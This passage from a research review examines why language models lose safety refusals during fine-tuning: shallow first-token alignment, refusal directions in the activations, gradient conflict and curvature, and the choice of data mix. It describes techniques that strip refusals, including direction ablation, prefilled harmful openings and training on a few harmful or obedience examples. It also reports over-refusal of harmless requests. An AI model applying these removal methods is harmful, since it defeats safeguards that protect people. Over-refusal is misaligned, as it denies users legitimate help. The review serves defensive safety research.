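Training made six passes over the 20 harmful requests for Qwen and four for Phi-4, or only 120 and 80 updates. On-policy training with the same cue and requests had a smaller effect, raising compliance to between 47% and 57%. The cue "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests, also raised compliance sharply. In tests of Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase in compliance grew with model size.

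These figures are peaks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded any version with more than 5% broken answers, because models that train on their own output for long enough start to produce nonsense. They then chose the remaining version with the highest combined score for compliance and harmfulness on a smaller set of requests. A developer who stopped training at another point could have seen less damage. But the chosen versions did as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, so a developer who checked only those skills would have had no reason to reject them.

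The researchers also tried more realistic feedback from another model playing a friendly user. They told it to accept refusals and never push for an answer, and at first it praised Qwen's refusals. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the on-policy version, however, the simulated user had to respond positively to whatever Qwen wrote, so it would also have praised harmful answers once Qwen began to give them.

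The evidence on harmless requests is mixed. In early trials, training on random harmless requests did not make models more compliant with harmful ones. To find requests that did, the researchers used answers from an already damaged model to estimate how far training on each candidate would shift the model towards harmful answers. A developer would be unlikely to assemble such a set by accident. But when the researchers picked the 20 requests with the lowest estimates, as a possible safeguard, Phi-4's compliance still rose from 26% to 55% off-policy, while Qwen's fell slightly.

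Compliance rates may also overstate the harm, especially for the models trained only on selected harmless requests. StrongREJECT, a second benchmark, rates how useful an answer would be for the harmful purpose on a scale from 0 to 100. These models scored only 24 (Qwen) and 21 (Phi-4), although they complied with most of the requests in SORRY-Bench.

### Why the two results need not conflict

Schaffelder and Gatt found that training a model on its own text did little damage on plain requests, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues found severe damage from a procedure built on the model's own answers. The main difference is whether the source of the training text changes during training. Schaffelder and Gatt's 8-billion-parameter model wrote all its answers before training began, then trained on those same answers for three epochs.

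Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two control experiments that come close to this. In one, they used ordinary fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers that the original model had written with the cue, and compliance fell slightly. In the other, they kept the self-distillation loss but used the original model as the teacher throughout, and compliance again did not rise. The cue also mattered, because "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it about the same even when the teacher kept changing.

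An invented example shows how an updated teacher could make such a difference. Suppose the odds that a model opens its answer with something other than a refusal are 1 to 1,000, and the cue raises the teacher's odds by 10%. If the student fully absorbs this increase, a fixed teacher can raise the student's odds to at most 1.1 to 1,000, however long training lasts. If the student instead becomes the teacher after each round, the cue raises the odds by another 10% each time, and after 100 rounds they are almost 14 to 1.

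Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect something like this, and they found that the changes were largest in the first few tokens of the answer. But the explanation is incomplete, because adding the cues to the original model's prompts left its compliance about the same or lowered it. Repeating a push towards refusal should not produce compliance, so the cues must have some other effect that the overall compliance rate does not show. The researchers call their account a first hypothesis and do not know which kinds of feedback cause the problem.

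The controls also do not explain Schaffelder and Gatt's jailbreak result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not add jailbreak texts to their test requests, so their models may have been vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the controls would not have shown it. One round of training on a model's own text therefore looks fairly safe for plain requests, but the evidence does not support the same conclusion for jailbreaks.

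When a model is trained in repeated rounds, a safety test of the first version is little evidence that the tenth is safe. *ReSI* (2026) proposes running automated attacks in each round to find failures in the current model, then using the successful attacks to guide its next round of training. A new version replaces the current one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests.

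## Why refusals give way during further training

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the loss of refusals. Refusals may depend too much on their first few words, or on one pattern in the model's internal calculations. Training on a new task may change weights that refusals rely on. The new examples may also resemble the original safety examples so closely that they undo what the model learned from them. Researchers have tested each explanation by changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect on refusals.

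### The first few words of an answer

Aligned models tend to refuse in the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An aligned Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". The researchers argue that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens, and they call this shallow alignment.

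Starting a model's answer with a refusal makes a harmful answer much less likely, even if the model has had no safety training. The pretrained Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the pretrained Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the model likely to open with an apology.

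To find out where safety training had made a difference, the team used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the same requests. They gave each answer $y$ to the aligned and pretrained versions of a model and compared the two sets of predictions at every position $k$:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

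For both Llama and Gemma, $D_k$ was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the pretrained model would. The researchers confirmed this by supplying the start of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42.1% of requests when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when given 40.

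Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train refusals. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what would follow one.

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on one token. Suppose that an aligned model answers a certain harmful request with a refusal word first 95% of the time and "Sure" first 5% of the time. After the refusal word it goes on to give harmful help in 2% of cases, and after "Sure" in 90%. The overall chance of a harmful answer is

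$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.064$$

If fine-tuning shifts the first-token probabilities to 75% for a refusal opening and 25% for "Sure" and changes nothing else, the chance of harmful help becomes $0.75 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.24$, nearly four times as high. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, a rise from 49% to 51% for "Sure" would switch it to the opening that usually leads to harmful help.

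In real training, the model's predictions for the first tokens of an answer also change fastest. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the loss was highest at the first few positions because the aligned model gave those tokens the lowest probability. The gradients, which determine how far each token pushes the weights, were also largest at those positions. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

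If the opening tokens are what matters, protecting them should protect refusals. Qi and colleagues changed the loss so that each token's gradient carries a weight of

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^{\beta_t}}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to that token. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as $p_{\text{new}}$ rises, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is large. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time training has made a token ten times as probable, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5%.

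| Training data | Ordinary loss | Opening tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful pairs | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Summaries of chat messages (SAMSum) | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries (SQL Create Context) | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The model still learned the harmless tasks, though its maths accuracy reached only 37.4% instead of 41.7%. For Llama, then, most of the damage depended on changes to the first five tokens. It's less clear why training on chat summaries changes how the model opens its answer to a harmful request. Perhaps any training on direct answers makes an apology less likely. But the same three harmless datasets hardly affected Gemma, whose rate stayed between 2.0% and 2.9% under the ordinary loss, and a dependence on opening words does not explain why the two models differ.

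Researchers can also make alignment deeper. Qi and colleagues further trained the Llama model on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When they supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful rate was 2.8% instead of 42.1%. The deeper model also lost less safety during later fine-tuning on harmless data, although harmful data could still undo its refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that ordering the training in stages also deepened alignment. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

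A model can continue a harmful answer even while its internal state registers the harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and found that the model's internal state at those points separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on. The link between detecting harm and refusing seems to be shallow, rather than the detection itself, so the internal state is worth examining directly.

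### A direction in the activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. One can picture such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

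$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation at one layer and one token position after the instruction. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

In two dimensions, if harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), the refusal direction would be their difference, (2, 0), which lies along the horizontal axis. Removing it from a prompt at (3.2, 0.9) would leave (0, 0.9). The model would keep whatever the vertical axis represents but could no longer use the horizontal axis to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

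The team removed and added the direction in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, a Gemma model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it. Even so, removing it did not always produce harmful answers. When the team removed it permanently by editing the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in another test without the default system message, but to only 22.6% with it.

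Later work has found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025. In one, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. In the other, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, which they read at the instruction, and for refusal, which appears just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the sign of harmfulness in place.

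*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on behaviour, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. A single direction can therefore be useful for controlling refusals even if other components also produce them.

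The existence of a refusal direction doesn't explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals. Training may turn the direction away from its original position. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested this by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in succession: code, German summaries and science questions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recalculated the direction after each task and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

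Averaged over three task orders, the similarity fell to 0.74 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama. Harmful answers rose from 52.1% to 69.6% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 38.3% for Llama. When the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, the directions turned further, lowering the similarity to 0.72 and 0.83, but harmful answers fell to about 1% in both models. How far a direction has turned is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model has become more or less safe.

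They also removed each fine-tuned model's own direction to see how much refusals still depended on it. In the original Llama, this eliminated 69% of refusals. After training on the harmless tasks alone, it still eliminated 65%, although the model refused less often even before the removal. After training with safety examples, it eliminated only 6%. Refusals in that model must have come largely from somewhere else, possibly another direction or another layer. The test used one layer and 60 prompts, so it can't distinguish between those possibilities.

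Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for traces of refusal in a model that had stopped refusing harmful prompts after training on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They translated the activations after each layer into token scores, as though that layer were the last. For each harmful prompt, they subtracted the highest score for a compliant opening from the highest score for a refusal. In the aligned model, the difference ended up positive. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. This suggests that fine-tuning left the tendency to refuse in place but gave the model a stronger tendency to comply.

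The same team then swapped activations between the aligned and fine-tuned models, one layer at a time, and found that swapping the final layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused or complied. This was likely in any case, because the model computes its output directly from that layer, so the smaller effects of swapping earlier layers are more informative.

### What safety training adds to the weights

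Refusals may be easy to outweigh partly because safety training changes so little. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied these changes in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with something to apply it to, and only the combination determined whether the input was unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The researchers taught the models to follow instructions, then to output a special empty answer for unsafe ones. They also checked several findings in Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

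Let $\Delta W$ be the change that safety training makes to a weight matrix $W$. In the small models, $\Delta W$ had a marked effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones, separating their activations into two clusters. A single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variation in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. This result fits well with the refusal directions that Arditi's team found in full-sized models.

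Jain and colleagues tested whether $\Delta W$ was responsible by varying $\alpha$ in the weights $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the model before safety training, and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the model after it. Raising $\alpha$ moved the clusters further apart. Raising it above 1 made a model with fairly weak safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

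The study examines how refusals form, so applying it to later fine-tuning is an inference. If a small weight change $\Delta W$ creates refusals, another small change could offset it. Offsetting it would hardly change a loss calculated only on recipes and summaries, because $\Delta W$ barely affects the model's behavior on harmless inputs.

The study's findings may also explain why jailbreaks can become more effective after even mild training, as they did in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments. Successful jailbreak prompts produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. If a model only just refuses such a prompt, a slight change may be enough to make it answer.

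### How one task's training affects another

None of this explains why training on a harmless task should push the weights in a harmful direction. A simple approximation shows two ways it can happen. Define the safety loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ as the model's average loss on refusals of harmful requests, so that a higher loss means less probable refusals. One step of plain gradient descent on the new task changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - h\,g_{\text{task}}$, where $h$ is the learning rate. Expanding the safety loss around the old weights gives

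$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - h\,g_{\text{task}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - h\,(g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}) + \frac{h^2}{2}\, g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{task}}$$

The vector $g_{\text{task}}$ is the gradient of the task loss. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. The vector $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the safety loss. Their dot product is positive when similar changes to the weights would lower both losses, so the task step also improves safety a little. If lowering the two losses requires opposite changes, which researchers call gradient conflict, the dot product is negative. The minus sign in the middle term then cancels the negative sign of the dot product, making the term positive, and the safety loss rises.

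The matrix $H$ contains the curvature of the safety loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in each direction. At the bottom of a steep valley the slope is zero, but a step to either side still raises the loss. The last term measures that increase, so a task can damage refusals even if its gradient doesn't conflict with the safety gradient.

Doubling the learning rate $h$ doubles the middle term, which is proportional to $h$, and quadruples the last term, which is proportional to $h^2$. For example, suppose the dot product is −1 and the curvature product $g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H g_{\text{task}}$ is 100. At $h = 0.01$, conflict adds 0.010 to the safety loss and curvature adds 0.005. At $h = 0.02$, each adds 0.020. The formula describes a single small step, and common optimisers rescale gradients before applying them, so real training runs may not follow this pattern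 exactly.

There is direct evidence that task gradients conflict with the safety gradient. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that gradients from maths and code examples mostly pointed against the safety gradient. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the effect of removing the conflict. Whenever the dot product of the two gradients was negative, the method subtracted the part of the task gradient that opposed the safety gradient, which set the middle term to zero. Safety stayed stable under this method but declined under the others. However, in the run with the published gradient measurements, a quarter of the training examples were harmful, so conflict was to be expected, and the run is weaker evidence about training on recipes or maths problems.

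Guo and colleagues compared training on harmless examples chosen for the most conflict, for the least conflict, or at random. All three sets weakened safety to a similar degree, whereas the set with the least conflict should have left refusals intact if conflict were the cause. Conflict therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for the loss of refusals, though it may be enough to cause it.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, therefore focus on curvature. They assume that safety training has reached an optimum, which makes $g_{\text{safe}}$ zero and eliminates the middle term. For a small total change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is then approximately

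$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, plays the part of $H$. They also assume that only a few directions have high curvature.

Under these assumptions, a random update should be almost harmless. If 100 directions out of 10 billion mattered for safety, only about a hundred-millionth of the update's squared length would fall along them. Since real fine-tuning lowers safety, its updates can't be random with respect to those directions. Springer and colleagues propose that the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, but that the task gradient changes as the weights move and gradually turns the updates towards them.

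If the bend acts like a steady acceleration, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, $t^2$. The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, or $t^4$, so doubling the length of a short training run would multiply the loss by 16. This applies only to early training, and only to the loss on refusals, not the share of harmful answers. It doesn't explain why Vishnubhotla's team saw harmfulness rise for an epoch or two and then fall back.

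The theory implies that removing gradient conflict only at the start of training won't be enough. Gradient surgery recalculates both gradients at every step, so it can correct further drift once the weights have moved away from the safety optimum and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is no longer zero. Its success is therefore compatible with the theory.

Guo and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss, and the results only partly fit the theory. As expected, curvature for refusals was concentrated in a few directions, with the largest accounting for 49% of the measured total, compared with 27% for science questions. But safety training had made the loss about 100 times flatter in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

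Losing refusals may itself cause part of the increase in curvature. The researchers estimated curvature from the gradients of refusal answers, which are small when a model assigns a high probability to refusing and grow as that probability falls, whatever the reason. Limiting sharp curvature during training is a better test of whether it causes the loss of refusals. The researchers tried LoRA and ASAM, an optimiser designed to find flatter solutions. Both reduced the early damage, but their protection weakened as the training set grew.

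In these experiments, the share of unsafe answers from some models rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples, far more than in the 2023 tests with 50,000 examples. The researchers did the safety training themselves, and it may have been easier to undo than a developer's.

### Similarity to the original safety data

Some harmless datasets weaken a model's safety more than others, and the earlier safety training may be part of the cause. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that a model loses more safety when its new training data resembles its safety data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the team built their own aligned models from the pretrained Llama-2 7B and 13B. They used 52,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations and up to 7,774 harmful BeaverTails prompts paired with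 responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

For each new task, the researchers ranked the safety examples by average cosine similarity to the task data, using the activations at the last token of each example. They then trained separate models on the 5,000 most similar, the 5,000 least similar or 5,000 random safety examples, and repeated this with sets of 1,000. Only the safety data varied for each new task. The harmless tasks were Alpaca and 16,000 chat conversations with summaries from SAMSum. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for the sets of 5,000. The two "before" rows average over the tasks where the safety set depended on the task.

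| Model and new training data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7B, after Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, after SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, before | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 13B, after Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, after SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

In all four comparisons after training, the models with the most similar safety data gave harmful answers more often than those with the least similar. The largest gap was 10.3 percentage points, for the larger model after SAMSum. But the larger models already differed by about six points before the new training, so only about four points of that gap seem to come from how well their refusals lasted. The smaller models started out almost equal, so their gaps of 5.0 and 3.3 points are a fairer comparison.

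In one exception, when the researchers fine-tuned the 7B models on 100 harmful pairs, the most similar set of 5,000 led to slightly fewer harmful answers than the least similar set (67.0% against 69.7%). In another, which used sets of 1,000, the 7B model with random safety data did worst after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With all the safety examples, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 32.3% of requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, clearly lower rates than with only the 5,000 least similar examples. The larger model also did better with the full set. Since the full set includes the most similar examples, these results give a developer no reason to discard them.

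The format of the new examples may matter as well. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. This did more damage to the model's safety than 100 Alpaca examples chosen by an earlier method for their similarity to harmful data. The researchers attribute the damage to overfitting on examples that are too alike. But list answers also begin directly with the content, so their opening words could also be a cause.

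Schaffelder and Gatt found that training on unfamiliar text did the most damage to refusals of plain requests. They measured how far the training answers were from what the model would have written. Such answers can still come with prompts that resemble the model's safety examples, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the idea that this resemblance weakens refusals.

### Which explanations can be true together

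All four explanations could apply to the same training run. A harmless dataset might contain prompts that produce activations like those of the safety examples, but answers that start by helping. Its gradients would then change weights that refusals depend on. This would raise the score for compliance in the late layers and change the first word of the response. The explanations based on gradients and curvature cover how the weights change, while those based on directions and opening tokens cover where the effect appears.

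The explanations conflict only in their stronger forms. If only the opening words mattered, supplying a refusal opening should restore safety almost completely, as it did for the pretrained models. Guo and colleagues found that a fixed refusal opening could lower the rate of unsafe answers by 50% in models damaged by harmless data, which is a large effect but leaves many harmful answers unexplained. If the loss of refusals came only from rotating a single direction, models with similar rotation should be similarly unsafe, but the results with Mistral and Llama contradict that.

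It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning erases a model's ability to refuse or only overrides it. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored refusals, which they take as a sign that the model had kept the ability. Such quick recovery is strong evidence only if a model that had never learned to refuse would need more examples to reach the same refusal rate.

Changing the learning rate can help distinguish damage caused by conflict from damage caused by curvature. Doubling the rate should roughly double the damage if conflict is the cause and roughly quadruple it if curvature is. Examples without conflict should do no harm in the first case but should still do harm in the second. The comparison needs the same number of small steps at each rate. It also needs to measure the loss on refusals, because the share of harmful answers can jump when one opening word becomes more likely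 than another.

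## How permissive examples, the data mix and the learning rate change the result

The examples developers choose, the proportions in which they mix them, and the learning rate they set all affect how many refusals a model keeps after fine-tuning.

### From harmless to openly harmful examples

In permissive training examples, the assistant complies where an aligned model would refuse or hesitate. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a small share of openly harmful examples. They trained two aligned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, with LoRA for one epoch on 5,000 Alpaca examples. In a second run, 250 of the 5,000 examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows what percentage of 100 harmful test requests each model refused.

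| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with 5% harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 95 | 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 99 | 6 |

The 250 harmful pairs almost eliminated refusals. The survey reports attack success of 96% and 94%, but these figures are 100% minus the refusal rate, so they don't measure how useful the answers were. The pairs came from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. If the test requests came from the same list, as they did in another of the survey's tests, the models had trained on very similar requests.

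Llama's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after harmless training, which is more surprising because most earlier experiments found a fall or little change. Some of the rise may be chance, since the same unmodified model refused only 74% of 50 requests in the other test. If Li and colleagues kept Alpaca's few safety-related examples, which Qi and colleagues had removed, these could also have strengthened the model's initially mediocre refusals. The run was also short, using about a tenth of the full dataset.

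The survey includes a harsher test, in which models were fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 200 harmful examples mixed into 2,000 from a sentiment-classification task. Afterwards, the aligned Llama and Qwen models gave harmful answers to 89% and 90% of requests. A one-billion-parameter Llama model with no safety training reached 88.5% after the same fine-tuning, so the other two models' safety training no longer made any visible difference.

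Fine-tuning on harmless examples can greatly reduce a model's refusals. Li and colleagues also deliberately overfitted both aligned models to ten harmless questions and answers. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74% to 6%, and Qwen's from 100% to 22%. They suggest that Qwen kept more of its refusals because it started with more, but two models are too few to establish that.

Examples can also encourage compliance without mentioning a harmful request. Qi and colleagues wrote ten that teach a model to see itself as completely obedient. When Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, it failed to refuse 45.8% of the 520 AdvBench requests. When trained instead on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, it failed to refuse 18.5%. A few examples that change the assistant's role can evidently weaken refusals more than many examples of ordinary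 tasks.

### Choosing among harmless examples

Ordinary instruction datasets also differ a great deal in how much they weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Orca, a collection of instructions and answers from Microsoft Research. The model refused all 520 AdvBench requests after 15,000 Orca examples and all but one after 50,000. When trained on 14,400 Dolly examples instead, it failed to refuse 83.

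Orca was also slightly more similar to a public safety dataset than Dolly and Alpaca were. That seems to contradict Hsiung and colleagues, who found more damage when new training data resembled the safety data. However, Kim's similarity scores were between 0.002 and 0.013 on a scale up to 1, and the researchers doubted that such small values could explain the result.

A developer can also remove the riskiest examples from a dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) identifies these in Tulu 3, a large public instruction collection, by comparing each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe answers. Removing the 20% of examples that matched most closely lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak search by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The models' general ability stayed about the same or improved.

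This filter worked better than using a language model to judge which examples were unsafe. It removed examples such as arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which a model checking for harmful content would be unlikely to reject. The result also supports the idea that training on some harmless tasks changes the weights in the same direction as training on harmful answers.

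### Adding safety examples

Many developers mix safety examples into the task data, but they can rarely get the ones that originally aligned the model. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write replacements by prompting it to generate requests on safety topics and then answer them. They discarded duplicates, irrelevant requests and text with unusually high or low perplexity. They used a separate safety model to check the answers, and revised the unsafe ones instead of discarding them.

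They describe how well the substitute matches the original data with an identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(C_s \,\|\, \hat{C}) = \mathrm{KL}(D_s \,\|\, \hat{D}) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $C_s$ is the original safety data and $\hat{C}$ is the substitute. The first term on the right measures how much the generated requests differ from the original ones. The second measures how much the model's answers differ from the answers it was originally trained to give, and would be zero if the model had learned its safety training perfectly. In practice, the models gave some unsafe answers to their own requests, so the checking step matters.

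Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each of five tasks, covering maths, sentence completion, pronouns and medical questions. They replaced 10% of the task examples with safety examples, so the training set stayed the same size. They ran each experiment three times and used a safety model to classify the answers to requests from four public datasets. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers after training.

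| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Fine-tuning Llama with safety data it had generated itself reduced harmful answers to 0.58%, compared with 6.28% after fine-tuning without that data. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public. With that data, its rate of harmful answers was 0.60%, about the same as with the generated data.

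Aegis and BeaverTails are publicly available safety datasets, and adding BeaverTails made three of the four models far more harmful. This is especially odd because some of the test requests also came from BeaverTails. Fang and colleagues blame poor checking and limited coverage in public datasets, but limited coverage better explains why a dataset would fail to help than why it would do harm. Perhaps some of the BeaverTails answers were too compliant.

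According to the paper, its method consistently beats the public datasets, but Aegis did slightly better on Mistral. Mistral also lost accuracy. Its score on the pronoun task fell from 82.4% to 73.1% with its own safety data, and its score on medical questions fell from 56.9% to 52.7%. The other models' accuracy mostly changed by less than a point.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, also found that randomly chosen safety examples helped some combinations of model and task and harmed others. They suspected that many of the examples were redundant because the model already refused the requests in them. To test this, they divided harmful requests into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the second group led to fewer successful attacks than training on the first in all three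 of their models.

Fang and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They found that revising a model's unsafe answers and keeping the revised versions in the training set worked better than removing those answers. Where they had enough of these examples, they used them for half of their safety data.

Zhang's team then built a finer measure of what each example could add. At each layer, they computed a model's mean activations for known refusals and for known harmful answers. An answer's refusal score is its cosine similarity to the refusal mean minus its similarity to the harmful mean, averaged over layers. For each request, they subtracted the score of the model's current answer from the score of the dataset's safe answer, then chose the examples with the largest differences.

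With invented numbers, suppose the safe answer scores 0.25 and the model's own answer scores −0.10. The difference is 0.35, so the example is worth including. If the model already refuses and scores 0.22, the difference is only 0.03. With BeaverTails examples amounting to 1% of the task data, Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate across seven tasks was 13.7% with this method, compared with 59.2% with random selection.

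### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

A model trained on too many refusals may turn down harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Neither task accuracy nor a harmfulness score will reveal this. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured these unnecessary refusals directly in experiments on three successive tasks with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used a technique called replay, adding the same 500 safety examples to 5,000 task examples for each task. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a suspicious-sounding but harmless request with a helpful answer.

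There are two ways to learn from such examples. Supervised replay trains the model to produce the safe answers, using the ordinary loss. Distillation trains it to match the original model's logits, which are the raw scores it gives to every possible next token, along the same answers. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{new}}, z_{\text{original}})$$

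where $z$ stands for the logits and MSE is the mean squared difference. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training, including one on the tasks alone. The table shows the average results over three task orders, as percentages of 240 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused |
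|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

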